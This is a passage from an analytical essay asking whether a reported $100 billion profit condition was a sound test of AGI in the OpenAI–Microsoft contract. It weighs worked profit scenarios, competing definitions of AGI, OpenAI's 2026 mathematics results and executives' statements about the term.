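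The inference is still a good one because the new terms removed most of what a declaration could have changed. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and its revenue payments no longer depend on AGI. However, OpenAI's April announcement did not mention Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October terms, those rights would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. If that provision is still in force, a verified declaration could end Microsoft's access to the methods before 2030.

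## Is the ability to earn $100 billion a sound test of AGI?

The ability to earn $100 billion is a poor measure of general intelligence, because profit depends on competitors, costs and prices as well as on what a system can do. The profit test is easier to defend as a contract term, because Microsoft needed protection against an early declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board, and a test could provide that without measuring intelligence well.

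### Doing the work and keeping the money

People defined AGI in economic terms long before OpenAI's contract. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions. In one from 1997, an AGI would be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. In another, human-level AI means machines that can do most of the tasks people do for pay. The paper also quotes the reported $100 billion condition next to OpenAI's charter definition.

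These older definitions, like the charter's, are based on the work a system can do, while the profit test measures how much of that work's value its owner can keep. That share may be very small if most of the benefit goes to customers.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several families of AGI definitions and puts OpenAI's charter in the economic one. According to the paper, the best argument for economic definitions is that they measure what society cares about, which is AGI's effect on work. The objection is that "economic value is not a cognitive property". A system can displace workers because it is cheap, even if it doesn't think as well as they do, and it can match people at things nobody pays for. This objection applies even more strongly to the profit test, because the charter requires a system to be autonomous, work across much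 of the economy and outperform humans, while the profit test by itself requires none of these.

### Profit without AGI, and AGI without profit

Suppose a company sells $250 billion of online advertising a year, and a new AI system that chooses which advert each person sees raises its sales by 10%. If the system costs $5 billion a year to run, it adds $20 billion a year to profits and reaches $100 billion in five years, even though all it can do is choose adverts. If a competitor with 1% of the sales installed the same system and got the same 10% improvement, it would gain only $250 million a year. Even with no running costs, it would need 400 years to reach $100 billion, entirely because of its smaller share of the market.

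A technology company can also earn this much without AGI. Microsoft itself made a profit of about $100 billion in its 2025 financial year, mostly from software and cloud services.

Now suppose a system can do any job that a person can do at a computer, and customers use it in place of 50 million workers. Its abilities are the same in every row of this table:

| Situation | Yearly price per worker replaced | Yearly computing cost per worker replaced | Developer's yearly profit | Time to reach $100 billion |
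|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious competitor | $20,000 | $12,000 | $400 billion | 3 months |
| Competitors force the price down | $12,100 | $12,000 | $5 billion | 20 years |
| Computing is expensive | $20,000 | $19,900 | $5 billion | 20 years |
| Developer publishes the system for others to run | nothing | paid by users | nothing | never |

A lower price would attract more customers, but if the developer made $100 of profit per worker replaced, it would have to replace a billion workers to make $100 billion in a year.

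The reported condition was the *ability* to generate profits, which helps with the case in the last row. A developer that gave its system away could argue that it had been able to charge for it. The wording does not help when competition or computing costs hold profits down, because the developer could not have earned much more at a different price.

Nadella expected competition of this kind. In the February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that business customers want several suppliers and that open-source models would keep any one company from taking the whole market. He thought that large cloud companies would do well, but that the big winners would be the industries that use AI, not technology companies. OpenAI has since cut its prices aggressively, which Dina lists among the reasons its revenue growth recovered in the third quarter of 2026.

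If Nadella is right, the profit test would be hardest to pass once several companies had built AGI. OpenAI designed its capped returns with a single dominant AGI developer in mind, and the test also makes most sense if one developer dominates.

How much these errors would have mattered depends on whether the 2023 terms required OpenAI to meet both conditions or only one. If both were required, only the general system with many competitors would have been a problem, because Microsoft could have kept its full rights to something that was plainly AGI. If either was enough, Microsoft could have lost some of its rights because of a profitable narrow product.

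### Which profits count

A company's profits come from its products, staff, brand and existing customers together, so someone has to decide how much of the profit to credit to an AI system. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) asks how AGI would "generate" the profit, and whether this would require evidence that the AI itself had created new economic value.

Suppose ChatGPT makes $10 billion a year in profit after OpenAI adds a new model. If all of that counts, the model reaches $100 billion in ten years. But if ChatGPT would have made $7 billion a year with the old model, the new one adds only $3 billion a year and needs about 33 years. The Information's wording refers to "systems" in the plural, which might have let OpenAI count the profit from everything it sold. In Levy's account, the board had to judge a particular model, so it would have been hard for the companies to avoid deciding how much profit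 that model had added.

A declaration of AGI could also have raised the profits in the forecast. If OpenAI had $40 billion in annual revenue and $30 billion in costs before paying Microsoft its 20% share of revenue, it would pay Microsoft $8 billion and keep $2 billion. At that rate, it would need 50 years to make $100 billion. Without the payments, it would keep $10 billion a year and need ten years. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration would have ended these payments. If the 2023 terms had the same effect, OpenAI could have forecast enough profit to pass the test by assuming that it had already passed and no longer had to pay Microsoft.

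*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats the $100 billion benchmark as a sign that the economic case for AGI rests less on proven capabilities than on long-term financial speculation. That is a fair description of the test, which depends on a forecast, but it is less fair to the $100 billion figure, which is the sum of the caps on investors' returns and required no theory of what AGI would be worth.

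### Mathematical ability and revenue in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems in mathematics and related fields. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient way to do it. The proof comes with a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her and wrote that the AI's argument "invents a completely new bizarre code". Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists had rushed to publish their own milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread.

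The results were cheap to produce. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, gives a cost of about $2,000 for finding the solutions.

They also brought in little money directly, since OpenAI published them for anyone to read. Even if a buyer had paid $1 million for each of the 372, OpenAI would have received $372 million, less than 0.4% of $100 billion. One of the papers gives a faster method for multiplying large matrices, a calculation that AI models perform constantly. If that method ever became practical, OpenAI's competitors could use it too. OpenAI was still losing a lot of money.

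A system can do intellectual work of the highest standard that has almost no market price. But mathematics is only one field, and an unusual one because a computer can check the answers. Success there is weak evidence about whether a system could run a building project or calm an angry customer, so it doesn't follow that OpenAI had built AGI that the profit test would have missed.

The losses also don't show how much OpenAI's systems could earn, since much of the spending was on future models. Dina reports that OpenAI told investors it had ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue. At a 20% profit margin, which OpenAI is far from reaching, that revenue would produce $100 billion in profit over ten years.

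### The profit test as a contract term

Thurrott called the reported definition "patently ludicrous". He argued that AGI is a technical term and that people can find out whether a system qualifies by using it. If the companies cared about profits, he said, they could have tied the partnership to profits openly instead of "pretending to tie their partnership to AGI". Levy was more sympathetic in his WIRED article and defended having some benchmark.

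The ridicule is deserved if the profit test replaced the charter definition, as Thurrott assumed. If the companies required both, the profit test was a safeguard rather than a definition. Thurrott's alternative, with profits as the only condition, would have let OpenAI end Microsoft's access by selling enough of a narrow product, whether or not it had built anything like AGI.

Microsoft had good reason to want a safeguard, since OpenAI's board could make the charter finding alone. A declaration might have come as soon as September 2026, when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's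 *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Information Age ran the headline *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Brockman might have been more careful if Microsoft's rights had still depended on his answer. But under the old clause, Microsoft would have been glad to have a second condition that OpenAI could not meet just by announcing AGI.

The test would also have given a court something familiar to examine. Judges regularly estimate future profits, such as when awarding damages for a broken contract, and each side can call accountants to challenge the other's assumptions. Courts have no comparable experience of deciding whether a machine outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

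The usual objection, that a forecast can be just as disputable as the charter definition, is a serious one, as the two forecasts for the coding agent showed. But the companies could have narrowed the dispute by agreeing in advance on how to calculate the forecast. Agreeing on how to apply the charter definition would have been a much larger job, because they would have had to list the occupations in the economy and a way to test an AI system in each.

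Another argument for the test is that Microsoft's access would end only once the investors' claims were covered. The reported wording achieves this only in part, because it depends on OpenAI being able to earn the money rather than having paid it out. Microsoft could have lost access to new models before receiving any of its $92 billion. The contract could have avoided this by waiting until investors had received their maximum returns, which anyone could check from bank records. But OpenAI would then have had to keep sharing its most powerful systems with Microsoft for years after building them, which the AGI clause existed to prevent. A forecast of profits was a compromise between an early trigger and an easily verified one.

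The profit test was a compromise that favoured Microsoft, as Thurrott argued. Microsoft took 20% of OpenAI's revenue and sold OpenAI the computing power it needed, at a time when OpenAI could not look elsewhere for a better deal. Both payments reduced OpenAI's profits, so Microsoft had some influence over whether OpenAI could ever pass a test that protected Microsoft.

Aguilera Briones argues that a definition of AGI should be judged by its content and by who writes it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who can change it. If the purpose is to inform the public, the profit test does badly on the last three, because two companies with a stake in the outcome controlled it and kept the text private, as is normal for a commercial contract. The October 2025 expert panel moved one of these jobs, verification, outside the companies.

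### Nadella's and Altman's doubts about the term

Nadella dismissed AGI declarations in general, telling Patel that for a company to claim an AGI milestone for itself was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". His own benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year, although he also mentioned 7%, and 5% for developed countries after inflation, in the same answer. Patel worked out that 10% growth would add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion. The $100 billion in the profit test is 1% of that annual increase, and OpenAI could have taken many years to earn it.

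Growth has one advantage over profit as a measure. It includes the benefits that go to customers, so it would register a general system even if competitors had forced its price down to cost. But it would not work in a contract with OpenAI, since nobody could separate the effect of one company's models from everything else that moves the world economy. It would also lag far behind the technology. Nadella expected businesses to adopt AI slowly because they would first have to change how they work. Requiring 10% world growth before Microsoft's licence ended would also have strongly favoured Microsoft.

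Nadella also objected that cognitive labour keeps changing. Once AI sorts a worker's email, the worker moves on to something else, and new kinds of work appear. This is a bigger problem for the charter definition than for the profit test, which uses a fixed sum of money. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall, so it makes up less of the economy's "economically valuable work", and people may still do most of the work that remains valuable.

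Altman's view of the term changed within months. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalls that early in 2025 Altman was eager to say that AGI appeared imminent. By that summer he was telling a business audience that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", because people define it differently and even the same person often uses different definitions (AI Magazine, 2025). In August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" (interview reposted by Newsio, 2025).

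The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that both chief executives dismissed the term while their companies were making contracts that depended on it. It also reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now aim to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point. This goal is more specific than AGI, but OpenAI would still set the standard and judge its own work against it.

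The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who finds that people use "AGI" in incompatible ways can stop using the term. But OpenAI and Microsoft had put it in a contract in 2019, and neither could remove it without the other's consent. Disagreement among their executives about what AGI meant therefore gave the companies more reason to attach a number to it.
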